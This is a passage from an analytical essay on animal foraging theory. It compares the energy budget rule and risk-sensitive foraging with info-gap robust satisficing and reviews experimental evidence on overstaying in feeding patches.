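which is the distance from the mean up to the threshold, measured in standard deviations. The probability of survival is

1 − Φ(z)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Survival therefore improves whenever z gets smaller. To see what extra variability does, hold the mean fixed and differentiate:

dz/dσ = (μ − R) / σ²

If the bird expects more than it needs (μ > R), more variability raises z and lowers its chance of survival. If it expects less than it needs, more variability has the opposite effect. The bird should therefore be risk-averse in the first case and risk-prone in the second, which is known as the energy budget rule.

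For a bird that needs 100 units, the chances of survival are:

| Expected energy at dusk | σ = 5 | σ = 20 | σ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 97.7% | 69.1% | 59.9% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90 | 2.3% | 30.9% | 40.1% |

If every site averages 110 units, the bird almost always survives at the steady site, and each increase in variability adds days on which it falls short. If every site averages 90, the bird needs an unusually good day to survive, so it will almost certainly die at the steady site and has a better chance at the variable ones.

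The bird will even accept less food on average to get more variability. A site that averages 80 units with a standard deviation of 20 gives it a 15.9% chance of survival, about seven times its chance at the steady site that averages 90. When it expects a surplus, it accepts a lower average to get steadiness instead. It should prefer 110 units with a standard deviation of 5 to 125 with a standard deviation of 20, because its chance of survival is 97.7% at the steadier site and 89.4% at the richer one.

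So an agent that cares only about reaching a threshold avoids risk when it expects to succeed and takes risks when it expects to fail, because missing the threshold by 50 units is no worse for it than missing by one. The info-gap model leaves out this behaviour because it cannot rank options that are all expected to fall short.

Whether such a bird is taking risks depends on what "risk" means. *The two faces of risk* (Autzen, 2023) distinguishes two meanings. Decision theorists usually mean the spread of possible outcomes, while most other people mean the possibility of harm. A bird that chooses the variable site when the average is 90 units is seeking risk in the decision theorist's sense. In the everyday sense it is avoiding risk, because it picks the option least likely to kill it. Autzen adds that economists usually take people's attitudes to spread as given, while foraging theorists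 derive an animal's attitude to spread from its need to avoid harm.

### From a step to a curve

An early objection to the rule, which Kacelnik and Bateson trace to 1983, was that risk-proneness must be very rare. As the table shows, gambling at an average of 90 units can bring the bird's chance of survival close to 50% but never above it. A species whose members often faced such days would soon die out.

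The objection depends on the bird making one choice for the whole day, but real birds can usually choose again after each meal. Suppose one site always gives 5 seeds and another gives 10 or none with equal probability. The bird's best chance of reaching its threshold depends on how many seeds it still needs and how many choices remain before dusk.

| Seeds still needed | At dusk | One choice left | Two choices left | Three choices left |
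|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1–5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6–10 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 11–15 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 16–20 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| 21–25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 26–30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |

A bird that needs 18 seeds with three choices left will die if it always takes the safe 5, because it will finish with 15. If it gambles all three times, it needs at least two wins and has a 50% chance. It can do better by gambling once and basing its next choice on the result. If it wins, it needs 8 more seeds and can collect them safely. If it loses, it has to win both remaining gambles, which has a 25% chance. Its overall chance is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 62.5%. A bird that can stop gambling once it is ahead faces much less danger than was assumed in the 1983 objection.

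The table also shows that at dusk the value function drops from 1 to 0 in a single step. With three choices left, it falls through 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125 on the way, so a bird short of its threshold benefits from getting closer to it. With many small meals ahead, the steps merge into a smooth S-shaped curve. Houston and Rosenström use this to correct Lim and colleagues, who thought that a standard economic measure of risk aversion could not apply to the energy budget rule because a step has no usable slope. The bird decides before dusk, when the value function is already a curve.

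The value of energy above the threshold also changes when the bird has more than one night to survive. Suppose it needs 100 units every night, finds 110 a day on average with a standard deviation of 20, and keeps any surplus for the next day. If it ends today with exactly 100 units, its chance of surviving tomorrow night is 69%. A surplus of 10 units raises that chance to 84%, a surplus of 20 to 93% and a surplus of 30 to 98%. Surplus energy therefore still has value, though each extra 10 units helps less than the last.

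Houston and Rosenström therefore reject the claim by the psychologist Sandeep Mishra and others that risk-sensitive foraging is a form of satisficing. (Foraging is risk-sensitive if an animal's choices depend on the variability of the food as well as the average amount.) They agree that in Stephens's model the animal is satisfied with any energy above the threshold, but this is true only at the last dusk that matters. On every earlier day, the animal has reason to want more energy than the threshold, and much of the theory assumes that it maximizes reproductive value throughout.

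This argument is a problem for robust satisficing as well as for Mishra. The info-gap forager gave up 270 expected units because its rule placed no value on a surplus. Its threshold could be raised to include a reserve for later days, but that would weaken the model's main prediction, since its foragers stay put only when their needs are low. The threshold still matters after the smoothing. In the two-night example, a bird that ends the first day one unit short loses its entire 69% chance, which is more than a surplus of one unit could ever be worth.

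### Thresholds for breeding and for starving by day

Survival may be all that matters in midwinter, but at other times an animal can turn spare energy into offspring. Houston and Rosenström illustrate this by adding a second, higher threshold for breeding. In their example, reaching only the survival threshold is worth 5, and reaching both is worth 7.

Suppose the bird needs 100 units of energy to survive and 130 to breed as well, and three sites all average 118. The steady site always gives 118, which is worth 5. A moderately variable site gives 103 or 133 with equal probability. The bird survives either way and breeds half the time, so the site is worth 6. A highly variable site gives 88 or 148 with equal probability, and since the bird now dies half the time, the site is worth only 3.5. The bird should choose the moderately variable site, but a bird following the energy budget rule never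 would, because it would always choose either the least variable option or the most variable one.

Rufous hummingbirds prefer an intermediate amount of variability in some experiments, and the biologist Andrew Hurly proposed the two-threshold model in 2003 to explain this. A breeding threshold also gives a well-fed animal a reason to take risks. Lim and colleagues consider an animal with a survival threshold of 1 and a breeding threshold of 3, weighted equally. If it expects to reach 2.9 and avoids risk, it will almost certainly survive but just miss the chance to breed. Adding a standard deviation of 1 raises the value of its prospects from 0.5 to about 0.72. If it expects only 1.1, the same variability lowers their value to about 0.28.

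Other causes of death make gambling more worthwhile. An animal that may die of disease or predation whatever it does gains less by waiting for a safe chance to breed. John McNamara and colleagues showed in 1991 that such an animal should choose the variable option when its reserves are high, and over a wider range of reserves as the background danger increases.

The risk of starving during the day has the opposite effect. A shrew can starve long before dusk, so it may have to avoid variability even when its average intake is too low to get it through the night. Kacelnik and Bateson describe a model with both dangers in which the animal should be risk-averse except near dusk, and even then should gamble only if its reserves are below what it will need overnight. If breeding also matters, the best policy can change from caution to gambling, back to caution, and to gambling again as reserves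 rise.

In all these models, animals maximize survival or reproductive success, but the best choice for an animal with given reserves differs from model to model. It is therefore easy to show that an animal could be maximizing something, but much harder to show in advance which model describes it.

### Evidence from feeding experiments

Thomas Caraco and colleagues reported the first experimental support in 1980. They let yellow-eyed juncos, small North American songbirds, choose between two feeding stations. One gave a fixed number of millet seeds and the other a variable number with the same average. The experimenters changed how long the birds had gone without food and how long they waited between trials, so that their energy budget was either positive, meaning they got enough food to meet their needs, or negative. The juncos were risk-averse on positive budgets and risk-prone on negative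 ones, as the rule predicts.

Kacelnik and Bateson found a flaw in the method. To keep the birds' overall rate of intake constant, the experimenters made them wait longer after a larger meal, so the variable station varied in delay as well as amount. This matters because animals almost always prefer variable delays to fixed ones, whatever their energy budget.

In 1990 Caraco's group avoided the problem by changing the temperature. Juncos need more energy in the cold, so the same meals that gave them a surplus at 19°C left them short at 1°C. The birds chose the variable station about 60% of the time at 1°C and 37% of the time at 19°C. This is a better test, although the shift is much smaller than the complete reversal expected of a strict maximizer. The birds may also have known too little about the stations. In each day's 40 trials, they had to try the variable station only eight times before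 they could choose freely. Kacelnik and Bateson calculate that an animal would need 96 tries to be 95% confident of estimating a probability of one-half to within 0.1.

Later results were less encouraging. In their 1996 review, Kacelnik and Bateson counted 19 experiments that varied the amount of food and manipulated the animals' needs. Fourteen found some shift in the predicted direction, but only eight found a complete switch between significant risk-aversion and significant risk-proneness. They suspected that the true record was worse, because experiments that find no effect are harder to publish. *Recent advances in our understanding of risk-sensitive foraging preferences* (Bateson 2002) reports that two attempts to produce the effect in starlings by changing their food intake failed. In 2013, Kacelnik and El Mouden assembled 35 studies, only 10 of which had found the predicted switch.

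The failures were more common in larger species. Among birds, Kacelnik and Bateson found that small species were more likely than pigeons, jays and starlings to respond to their energy budgets. That makes sense if the rule evolved to prevent overnight starvation, since a pigeon can live for long periods at 80% of its normal weight and one poor day is unlikely to kill it. But experimenters had tested variable delays only in the larger birds, so the comparison partly confounds body size with the kind of variability.

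Kacelnik and El Mouden prefer an explanation based on perception. Animals remember large amounts less precisely than small ones, and a bird that compares these imprecise memories will tend to prefer a steady amount to a variable one with the same average. On this account, risk-aversion is a side effect of how memory works and does nothing for survival. But Lim and colleagues point out that only eight of the 35 studies found consistent risk-aversion, fewer than found the switch that the energy budget rule predicts. Houston and Rosenström also list 15 studies in which animals, including pigeons, rats, monkeys and people, preferred an even chance of a large or small reward to a guaranteed reward of the average size, contrary to the perceptual theory's prediction.

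### Weak selection far from the threshold

Two replies defend the energy budget rule by changing what counts as a failure. In 2000 Sharoni Shafir reanalysed the experiments in Kacelnik and Bateson's review, asking how strong each preference was instead of whether it was statistically significant. He found that the animals' energy budgets determined the direction of their preferences, as the rule predicts, while the strength of those preferences rose continuously with the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). Shafir attributed this rise to perception, because animals can more easily tell a variable option from a steady one when its relative variation is large.

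Lim and colleagues think selection can explain the strength of the preferences too. They measure the pressure for risk-aversion by the difference in survival between a steady option and a variable one with the same average. In a rescaled version of their example, the animal needs 100 units and the variable option has a standard deviation of 33:

| Expected energy at dusk | Survival with steady option | Survival with variable option |
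|---|---|---|
| 110 | 100% | 62% |
| 150 | 100% | 93.5% |
| 230 | 100% | 99.996% |

Choosing the variable option is a serious mistake just above the threshold, but at an average of 230 units it lowers the animal's chance of survival by only about 1 in 25,000. Selection therefore does little to prevent it, and the animal may be risk-averse, risk-prone or indifferent. An experiment that finds no preference in well-fed animals is thus poor evidence against the rule. The same applies to animals so far below the threshold that even the variable option will almost certainly fail to save them.

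The argument is sound, but small reductions in survival can add up when an animal makes the same choice often. A choice that lowers survival by one percentage point each night would reduce a bird's chance of surviving a 100-night winter to about 37%, even if nothing else could kill it. Selection against the choice is weak only when the total reduction over the season is small. The defence also makes the rule less informative. If any behaviour is acceptable far from the threshold, experiments done there cannot support the rule either, and few experimenters know where their animals' threshold lies.

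Lim and colleagues suggest testing the same individuals across a wide range of average rewards. They cite encouraging evidence that, on positive budgets, hummingbirds become more risk-averse as their expected reserves approach the survival threshold, and starlings do so as the temperature falls. The starling result looks like the opposite of the junco result, but both fit the theory if the cold brought the starlings closer to their threshold without taking them below it. A critic could fairly reply that a theory that can explain both results needs an independent measurement of the threshold.

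Kacelnik and Bateson had made a similar complaint in 1996. When an experiment fails to support the energy budget rule, a defender can always say that a different risk-sensitive model applies, perhaps one with a breeding threshold or a danger of starving by day. They thought this flexibility damaged the theory. Stephens and Krebs had found much the same fault in satisficing. Nonacs and Dill were right that optimization generates models that an experiment can reject, but rejecting a model doesn't help much if defenders can always replace it with another.

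The order of an animal's choices offers a stricter test. In the example with three choices, a bird that gambles and loses is in greater need, so it should gamble again, and it can switch to the safe site after a win. Houston and Rosenström show that under the repeated version of the energy budget rule, an animal should never leave the variable option because of a loss. Yet monkeys and people often leave it after losing, and rats that have just won a gamble are very likely to repeat it. These animals may be using recent results to learn which option is better, which a bird that already knew the probabilities would not need to do. Houston and Rosenström recommend that experimenters report whole sequences of choices, because the usual practice of averaging over an animal's trials hides this difference.

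## Whether the more robust choice survives more often

The info-gap model of foraging contains no probabilities, so the more robust choice does not necessarily keep a bird alive more often. Sprenger described robust satisficing as maximizing the chance of an acceptable outcome. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* objects that this chance cannot be maximized in a model without probabilities, and quotes Ben-Haim's 1994 statement that his measure of tolerable error "has no connotation of likelihood".

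Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, raise a related worry that robustness may seem a good guide only because it is a hidden proxy for a probability. They are discussing long-term policy and a different method from Ben-Haim's, but one of their examples shows how this can happen. In 1972, three operations researchers measured the robustness of a first decision by the share of acceptable long-run outcomes that it left open. The researchers noted that this is the same as treating all outcomes as equally likely and valuing each at 1 if acceptable and 0 if not. Mogensen and Thorstad think the worry may have an answer.

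Ben-Haim tried to connect robustness with the chance of survival in the 2011 paper and a journal version, *Robust satisficing and the probability of survival* (2014). Both contain theorems about when the more robust of two choices is also more likely to succeed.

### One known site and one unknown site

One of the theorems covers the bird in Ben-Haim's foraging example, which knows its present site's yield, g₀, and can travel free to a site whose yield, g₁, it knows only roughly. If it leaves at time t, it will have collected tg₀ + (T − t)g₁ by dark, at time T. It survives if this is at least Gmin, which means that

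g₁ ≥ (Gmin − tg₀) / (T − t)

The right side is the break-even yield, the lowest yield at the new site that would keep the bird alive. Each leaving time has its own break-even yield, and the bird's probability of survival is the probability that g₁ is at least that high.

Ben-Haim sets T and g₀ to 1 and the estimate of g₁ to 1.1. Suppose the bird needs 0.9 units. The break-even yield is 0.889 if it leaves at time 0.1 and 0.833 if it leaves at time 0.4. Any new site that would save the bird if it left early would therefore also save it if it left late, while a site that yields 0.85 would save it only if it left late. Leaving late is thus at least as likely to succeed, whatever the probabilities of the different yields.

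Robustness ranks the two departures in the same order, because the formula for it can be rewritten as

robustness = (estimated g₁ − break-even yield) / s

where s is the estimated error in g₁, here 0.1. The estimate and s are the same for every leaving time, so a lower break-even yield always means greater robustness. Leaving at 0.4 has a robustness of 2.67 and leaving at 0.1 has 2.11. That completes the proof for this case: the more robust departure has the lower break-even yield, and the new site is at least as likely to reach a low yield as a higher one.

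The more robust choice makes survival at least as likely, but not always more likely. If the new site never yields less than 0.95, the bird survives whether it leaves early or late, so the extra robustness gains it nothing. Ben-Haim's 2011 paper states the result as an exact equivalence, in which a more robust choice always makes survival strictly more likely. That holds only if the true yield sometimes falls between the two break-even yields. Ben-Haim's lecture notes, Technion's *Robust-Satisficing Behavior* (2020), make the weaker and safer claim that survival is at least as likely.

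A rearrangement of the break-even formula shows why the bird's needs decide which departure is better:

break-even yield = g₀ − (Tg₀ − Gmin) / (T − t)

Tg₀ − Gmin is the surplus the bird would have if it never left its present site. It can use that surplus to make up for a poor new site, and the less time it spends there, the poorer the site it can survive. If Tg₀ is less than Gmin, the bird has a deficit instead and needs as long as possible at the new site to make it up. The ranking therefore reverses when Gmin equals Tg₀, much as it does under the energy budget rule.

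The theorem behind this example applies to many other decisions, provided that they meet these conditions:

- Only one quantity is unknown, and a higher value of it is never worse (or never better) for the animal, whichever option it takes.
- The animal's choice does not change the probabilities of that quantity's possible values.
- The choice does not change the ranges of error the animal considers either, and those ranges widen smoothly.
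- Both options have some robustness, and neither has an unlimited amount.

This result holds even if the bird's estimate is poor. Suppose the new site's yield is normally distributed with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so that the bird's estimate of 1.1 is far too high. A bird that needs 0.9 units then survives 37% of the time if it leaves at 0.4 and 19% of the time if it leaves at 0.1. The estimate has no effect on how the leaving times rank. Their ranking depends only on whether the present site would provide enough by itself, and a bird could act on that without any idea of the odds elsewhere. This is an advantage over the intake maximizer, which leaves at once because 1.1 is more than 1.

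A bird that knew the probabilities and maximized its chance of survival would rank the leaving times in the same order as a robust satisficer. The theorem shows that a robust satisficer can sometimes match this maximizer while knowing much less, but cannot do better.

### How much the advantage is worth

Ben-Haim's example contains no probabilities, so to see how large the advantage might be, suppose g₁ is normally distributed with a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1.

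| Survival threshold | Robustness, leaving at 0.4 | Robustness, leaving at 0.1 | Survival, leaving at 0.4 | Survival, leaving at 0.1 | Survival, never leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.33 | 3.22 | 99.9993% | 99.94% | 100% |
| 0.90 | 2.67 | 2.11 | 99.6% | 98.3% | 100% |
| 0.95 | 1.83 | 1.56 | 96.7% | 94.0% | 100% |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 100% |
| 1.05 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 56.6% | 67.2% | 0% |

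The late leaver survives more often when the threshold is below 1. Its advantage peaks at about 2.7 percentage points, at a threshold of about 0.95, and almost vanishes as the threshold falls further. A bird that needs only 0.7 units would starve about seven times in a million if it left early and about once in a billion if it left late. Leaving late also reduces its expected food by 0.03 units, or nearly 3%, whatever its threshold.

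The difference in robustness, by contrast, grows as the threshold falls, from 0.56 at a threshold of 0.9 to 1.11 at 0.8 and 1.67 at 0.7. When an animal needs less food, the robustness gap between its options therefore widens even as the choice stops affecting its survival. Even where the theorem holds, it guarantees only which option gives the higher chance of survival, not that the difference is large enough to justify giving up any food.

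A defender of robust satisficing could object that a normal distribution makes disasters too rare. Suppose instead that the other site has a 1% chance of being completely bare. A bird that needs 0.3 units would starve there if it left at 0.1, but would already have enough if it left at 0.4. Staying longer would then be worth a full percentage point of survival at a threshold far below the expected intake. This is a fair objection, and it means that the value of robustness to a well-fed animal depends almost entirely on how often yields collapse. (The example also depends on the bird being unable to go back. Travel is free in this model, so a real bird that found the other site bare would simply return.)

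The choice between 0.1 and 0.4 looks rather artificial, since the last column of the table shows that never leaving beats both at any threshold up to 1. At a threshold of 1.01 units, never leaving is certain to kill the bird, while leaving at once gives it an 82% chance of survival. The example therefore supports advice that few people would dispute, which is not to gamble with food you need when you already have enough.

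### When both sites are uncertain

In the 2005 model, the bird is unsure of both sites and the flight between them uses energy. In the earlier example, the estimates are 5 units a minute for staying and 6 for moving. The bird has 60 minutes left, the flight uses 30 units and the threshold is 100. Staying is more robust, at 0.667 compared with 0.639 for moving. The Technion notes present a version of this model, followed by the claim that maximum robustness means maximum probability of survival.

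In this model, the more robust choice does not necessarily keep the bird alive more often. Staying keeps it alive if the present site yields at least 100/60, or 1.67, units a minute. Moving keeps it alive if the other site yields at least 130/60, or 2.17, units a minute. Because the sites are different, the lower threshold may not be the easier one to reach. Some days the bird would survive only by staying and other days only by moving, and we can't tell which days are more common without probabilities.

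Suppose the true yields are normally distributed around the bird's estimates, with a standard deviation of 2 units a minute at the present site and 1 at the other. The break-even yield is then 1.67 standard deviations below the estimate at the present site and 3.83 below it at the other. Staying, the more robust choice, gives the bird a 95.2% chance of survival, and moving gives it more than 99.99%. The bird would starve about once in 21 such periods if it stayed and about once in 16,000 if it moved.

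The example does not depend on such a large difference between the sites. If both standard deviations are 2, moving still has the better odds, at 97.2%. Staying becomes safer only when the standard deviation at the other site exceeds 2.3. If it is 2.4, each site's errors are the same proportion of its estimate, and the bird survives 95.2% of the time by staying and 94.5% by moving. So the 2005 model's assumption of proportional errors seemed to avoid the need for probabilities, but it gives the right answer here only when it happens to match them. Mogensen and Thorstad have a similar worry.

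One way to bring the 2005 model within the theorem is to assume that a cold spell cuts the yield of every site in the wood by the same proportion, so that the bird again faces a single unknown. The bird then survives by staying if yields are at least 33.3% of its estimates, and by moving if they are at least 36.1%. Staying is therefore more robust, and a bird that stays survives at least as often as one that moves, whatever the probabilities of different yields. But the choice affects survival only on days when yields fall between those two figures, and the result doesn't cover local changes, such as a flock of competitors landing at one site.

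### What the animal would have to know

The Technion notes include a second theorem that allows uncertainty to differ between options. It requires that the animal measure its possible error about each option in that option's own standard deviations, and that the options' true values have distributions of the same shape. An option's robustness is then the number of standard deviations between its estimate and the threshold, and greater robustness always means a better chance of survival. The animal need not know the shape, and the result holds whether the distributions are all normal, all uniform or all exponential.

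This result is useful, but it brings robust satisficing very close to the theory it was supposed to replace. The robustness in this theorem is the z of Stephens's winter bird with the sign reversed. To calculate it, a bird must have a sound estimate for each site and know how variable the sites are relative to one another. The bird still lacks a complete probability distribution, but it knows more than the forager in the 2005 model, which had no idea how wrong its estimates were.

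Ben-Haim's most general theorem replaces these requirements with one called "coherence". Informally, an animal's error ranges are coherent with the real probabilities if the two overlap, even slightly, in the information they contain. The formal definition is stricter and has two parts, both of which must favour the same option. In Ben-Haim's proof, the first part amounts to that option being more likely to survive and the second to its being more robust. Coherence is therefore little more than agreement between the survival and robustness rankings of the two options, which is what the theorem is supposed to establish. Checking for coherence can still help in a particular case, and Ben-Haim works through several from finance and economics, but the theorem gives no reason to expect a bird's error ranges to be coherent with the real probabilities.

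Ben-Haim accepts that the conditions may fail in practice, and cites a 2009 thesis by Lior Davidovitch showing that a theorem of this kind needs very strict conditions. He replies that animals could arrive at suitable error ranges by trial and error without being aware of it. Those whose ranges fitted the real probabilities would survive more often, so selection would favour them. That may be true, but selection would equally favour any other habit that kept birds alive as often, including a simple rule for when to leave that didn't use error ranges.

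The argument is also about evolution, which the theorems do not describe. Ben-Haim writes that "Robust-satisficers will tend to dominate in competitive evolution", but also cautions that the paper "does not deal with evolutionary processes per se" and that real foraging is far more complicated than the example. The foraging model follows one animal until nightfall and does not include reproduction or competition with other animals.

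## Why animals stay too long at feeding sites

Animals tend to stay in a feeding patch longer than the marginal value theorem predicts, and this is the main evidence for robust satisficing. Carmel and Ben-Haim compared observed residence times with the theorem's predictions in 26 studies. The animals stayed longer than predicted in 19 of them and about as long as predicted in four, while the other three fitted neither theory. Later experiments have found that both people and animals overstay, which researchers now often call overharvesting. But several other explanations also predict overstaying, and most don't involve a survival threshold.

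### The 26 studies

Carmel and Ben-Haim searched a database for papers published since 1977 with the keyword "Marginal Value Theorem" and selected the 26 studies that tested the theorem and allowed a direct comparison between predicted and actual stays. Twenty-four of them had appeared in an earlier survey. In 2001 Nonacs, in *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem*, also reviewed 26 studies and found that foragers rather consistently stayed too long. Carmel and Ben-Haim dropped several studies from the earlier list as irrelevant to the theorem and two more because the data were sparse or equivocal. They added one study on pigeons and one on bluegill sunfish, both of which found long stays. Without these two, the count of studies finding long stays would be 17 of 24 instead of 19 of 26, so the additions hardly affect the result.

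How long animals overstayed varied widely. In a 1977 study of great tits, the experimenter made all the patches equally good and varied how hard it was to travel between them. The birds' average stays matched the theorem's prediction in five experiments and were 20–50% longer than predicted in seven. Carmel and Ben-Haim counted the study as evidence for robust satisficing. Bluegill sunfish hunting insect larvae among artificial plants stayed 4% to 157% longer than predicted. Fruit flies in a cage of hawthorn trees stayed up to 25 times as long as predicted, although a few left early.

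In a 1985 study, 15 of 16 starlings stayed longer than a rate-maximizing model predicted when one patch in each pair was empty. In a 1994 study, 11 of 12 starlings behaved as the theorem predicted when all the patches were equally good and only the travel time changed. The starlings in the first study had to find out whether a patch contained any food, which suggests that uncertainty about the patch affected how long they stayed. But the info-gap model doesn't explain the difference between the studies, because it ranks staying and moving the same way however large the animal's errors are.

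Some of the studies were not about feeding. Two of the 19 concerned parasitoid wasps, which search for other insects to lay their eggs in. A wasp that finds too few hosts leaves fewer offspring but doesn't starve, so the model's survival threshold has no obvious meaning for it. One of the three studies that fitted neither theory found that male dung flies copulated for 14% less time than predicted.

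Counting the studies is also a weaker test than the one Carmel and Ben-Haim proposed, which would refute robust satisficing if animals left on time under their three conditions for disagreement. They argued that most or all of the studies met those conditions, so the four studies that agreed with the theorem count against robust satisficing, at least for the animals involved. Checking that animals overstay only under these conditions would require studies in which the conditions did not hold, and the survey has few, if any.

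### The unmeasured threshold

Most of the studies easily met two of the conditions. An animal that has stayed longer than the theorem predicts is normally in a patch that yields less than the average elsewhere, and most of the experiments ran for several hours a day, which left plenty of time to forage. But Carmel and Ben-Haim had only indirect evidence that the animals needed little food. They wrote that quantifying the threshold was "not feasible", and pointed out that the laboratory animals faced no predators and that none of the studies had reported a death.

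These are good reasons to think that the threshold was low. But how long a robust satisficer stays depends on how low the threshold is. In the earlier example, where an intake maximizer leaves when the current yield falls to 5.5 units a minute, a robust satisficer leaves at 5.2 if it needs 200 units, at 4.6 if it needs 100 and at only 0.9 if it needs 5. A laboratory animal may need almost nothing from the patch, because its keepers will feed it afterwards. The model then implies that the animal should hardly ever leave, yet the great tits stayed at most 50% too long on average. Without a measured threshold, almost any amount of overstaying can fit the model.

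Carmel and Ben-Haim's survey allows a crude comparison between three studies in which the animals could eat freely outside the trials and four in which the experimenters kept them at 80–90% of their normal weight. Robust satisficing predicts that animals stay longer when they need less food, so the freely fed animals should have overstayed more. But the underfed armadillos, guinea pigs, pigeons and jays overstayed in all four studies, while the freely fed animals did so in only two of three. In the third, great tits left rich patches too soon and poor patches too late. These studies are too few and too different to settle the question, but they show no sign of the predicted effect.

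### Hunger and danger

Nonacs reasoned that if the theorem were merely imprecise, animals should leave too early about as often as too late. They mostly left too late, so he suspected that the theorem's simplifying assumptions biased its predictions. The theorem considers only the rate of energy intake, so Nonacs turned to state-dependent behaviour, in which hunger and predators also affect the best choice.

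The seed-eating bird from the first example, which gets the most seeds per minute by leaving after 10 minutes, shows how danger can lengthen a stay. Suppose that hawks hunt along its 10-minute route to the next patch, and that the risk of each flight is as bad for the bird's reproductive value as losing 20 of the 100t / (t + 10) seeds it finds in t minutes. The bird should then maximize

(100t / (t + 10) − 20) / (t + 10)

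which is highest at t = 15. The bird stays 50% longer than the theorem predicts because each flight is dangerous, although it knows exactly what every patch will yield.

If the bird is so hungry that each seed is worth twice as much to it, the same danger is equivalent to losing only 10 seeds, and the best length of stay falls to about 12 minutes. A hungrier bird therefore leaves sooner, as robust satisficing predicts, but it does so because it has more reason to accept danger.

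Carmel and Ben-Haim regard such additions as repairs to a failing theory. They say that needing an added factor to make the predictions fit is a reason to consider a different theory. This complaint is reasonable if biologists choose the factor only after seeing the results. But an experimenter can measure or remove danger, and nobody measured the survival threshold in the 26 studies either.

Animals also overstay in laboratories without predators, where danger cannot be the immediate cause. In *Sex differences in patch-leaving foraging decisions in rats*, Garcia, Gupta and Wikenheiser (2023) built two arenas joined by a corridor and dropped sugar pellets into whichever arena the rat was in, less often the longer it stayed. A rat that left had to wait in the corridor for up to a minute before the other arena opened. The ten rats stayed longer when the wait was longer, as the theorem predicts,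 but they consistently stayed too long, males more than females. Perhaps rats treat any move as dangerous because moving was dangerous for their ancestors, but that explanation is hard to test in an arena that has always been safe.

The experiment is also a problem for robust satisficing, because changing patches took the rats time but little energy. In the 2005 model, a robust satisficer stays longer than an intake maximizer only if travel between patches uses extra energy. The rats had only a short walk, and people in computerized foraging tasks usually just wait for the next patch to appear. The 2005 model therefore gives little reason to expect overstaying in these experiments. A version in which the forager knows its present patch better than the next one could still predict overstaying, but the main cause of long stays would then be what the forager knows, as in learning theories.

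### Learning what a patch is worth

An animal that doesn't know whether it is in a good patch has to stay for a while to find out. Suppose half of all patches contain one prey item, and a bird has a 20% chance of finding it in each minute of searching. After five minutes without success, the chance that the patch contains prey falls from 50% to about 25%. If the patch is empty, an observer who knows this will think the bird wasted five minutes, even if searching that long was the best policy.

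Kilpatrick, Davidson and El Hady (2021), in *Uncertainty drives deviations in normative foraging decision strategies*, analysed a forager that knows how common each type of patch is and uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate of the current patch each time it finds food or fails to. Even this ideal learner stays longer in poor patches and leaves rich ones sooner than the theorem predicts. It needs time to recognize a poor patch, and a run of bad luck can make a rich patch seem poor.

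The result is purely theoretical, but it fits two of the three studies that Carmel and Ben-Haim could not assign to either theory. In one, great tits left rich patches too quickly and poor ones too slowly, as the model predicts. In the other, rats overused bad patches and underused good ones. Learning may also explain some of the studies counted as support for robust satisficing. For example, one species of parasitoid wasp spent too long in poor patches, but less so as it gained experience. But learning can't explain why pigeons in a 1987 study stayed too long in every patch and overstayed most in the better ones.

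Webb, Steffan and colleagues (2024), in *Foraging Under Uncertainty Follows the Marginal Value Theorem with Bayesian Updating*, looked for this kind of learning in eight mice. The mice ran between two ports that dispensed sugar water at a falling rate. On different days the track was 1 or 4 metres long, and the water ran out at one of four speeds. The mice stayed longer when the track was longer and when the water ran out more slowly, as the theorem predicts. They overstayed mainly when it ran out quickly, as if they underestimated how fast the patch was declining. A model that gave each mouse its own mistaken beliefs about the task predicted how long it stayed with a typical error of 4.1 seconds, compared with 4.9 for the theorem with the true values. The improvement isn't surprising, since they chose the beliefs that best fitted the stays. The mice also tended to stay longer when several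 drops happened to arrive in quick succession, making the patch seem richer than it was, which is better evidence of learning.

Foragers may also be unsure what kinds of patch exist. Harhen and Bornstein proposed in 2023 that overharvesting results from optimal learning and adaptability, as cited in *Human foraging strategies flexibly adapt to resource distribution and time constraints* (Simonelli, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2025). On this view, a person who has encountered only a few patches has to work out the structure of the environment before judging whether the next patch is likely to be better.

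Simonelli and colleagues' experiment supports the idea that inexperience contributes to overharvesting. They had 34 people steer an astronaut around four areas, opening boxes of coins. The first box in a rich area held eight coins and the fifth held four, while in a poor area the boxes went from five coins down to one. It took about 3.4 seconds to reach another box in the same area and about 6.1 seconds to reach one in a new area. Over 40 rounds, the players came to open fewer boxes in the first area, visit more areas and collect more coins. But they also learned to move faster, so not all of the change came from learning when to leave.

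If uncertainty causes overstaying, animals should overstay more where food is less predictable. Garcia and Wikenheiser (2025), in *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, tested this with four rats in the two-arena apparatus. One type of patch usually delivered single pellets. In the riskier type, deliveries were half as likely but twice as large, so the average was the same. Garcia and Wikenheiser calculated that the best stay was 89 seconds when the corridor delay was 5 seconds and 147 seconds when it was 30. The rats overstayed in both types of patch at both delays, but they did not stay longer in the riskier patches. They left the riskier patches sooner than the steadier ones when the delay was short, and there was no difference when it was long.

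The rats also overstayed more as each session went on. Their first visits were close to the best length or shorter, but later visits in some conditions were nearly twice the best length. If overstaying came from unfamiliarity with the patches, it should have decreased over the session. This evidence is far from conclusive because it comes from only four rats, and Garcia and Wikenheiser note that mice, macaques and people in similar experiments have shortened their stays over a session.

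Robust satisficing could explain the rats' longer stays, because an animal that has already eaten needs less from the rest of the session. But by the same argument, Webb and colleagues' mice should have stayed longer as they ate more, and they gradually shortened their stays instead. Webb and colleagues suggest fatigue or satiety as the reason. If it was satiety, being less hungry had the opposite effect to the one robust satisficing predicts.

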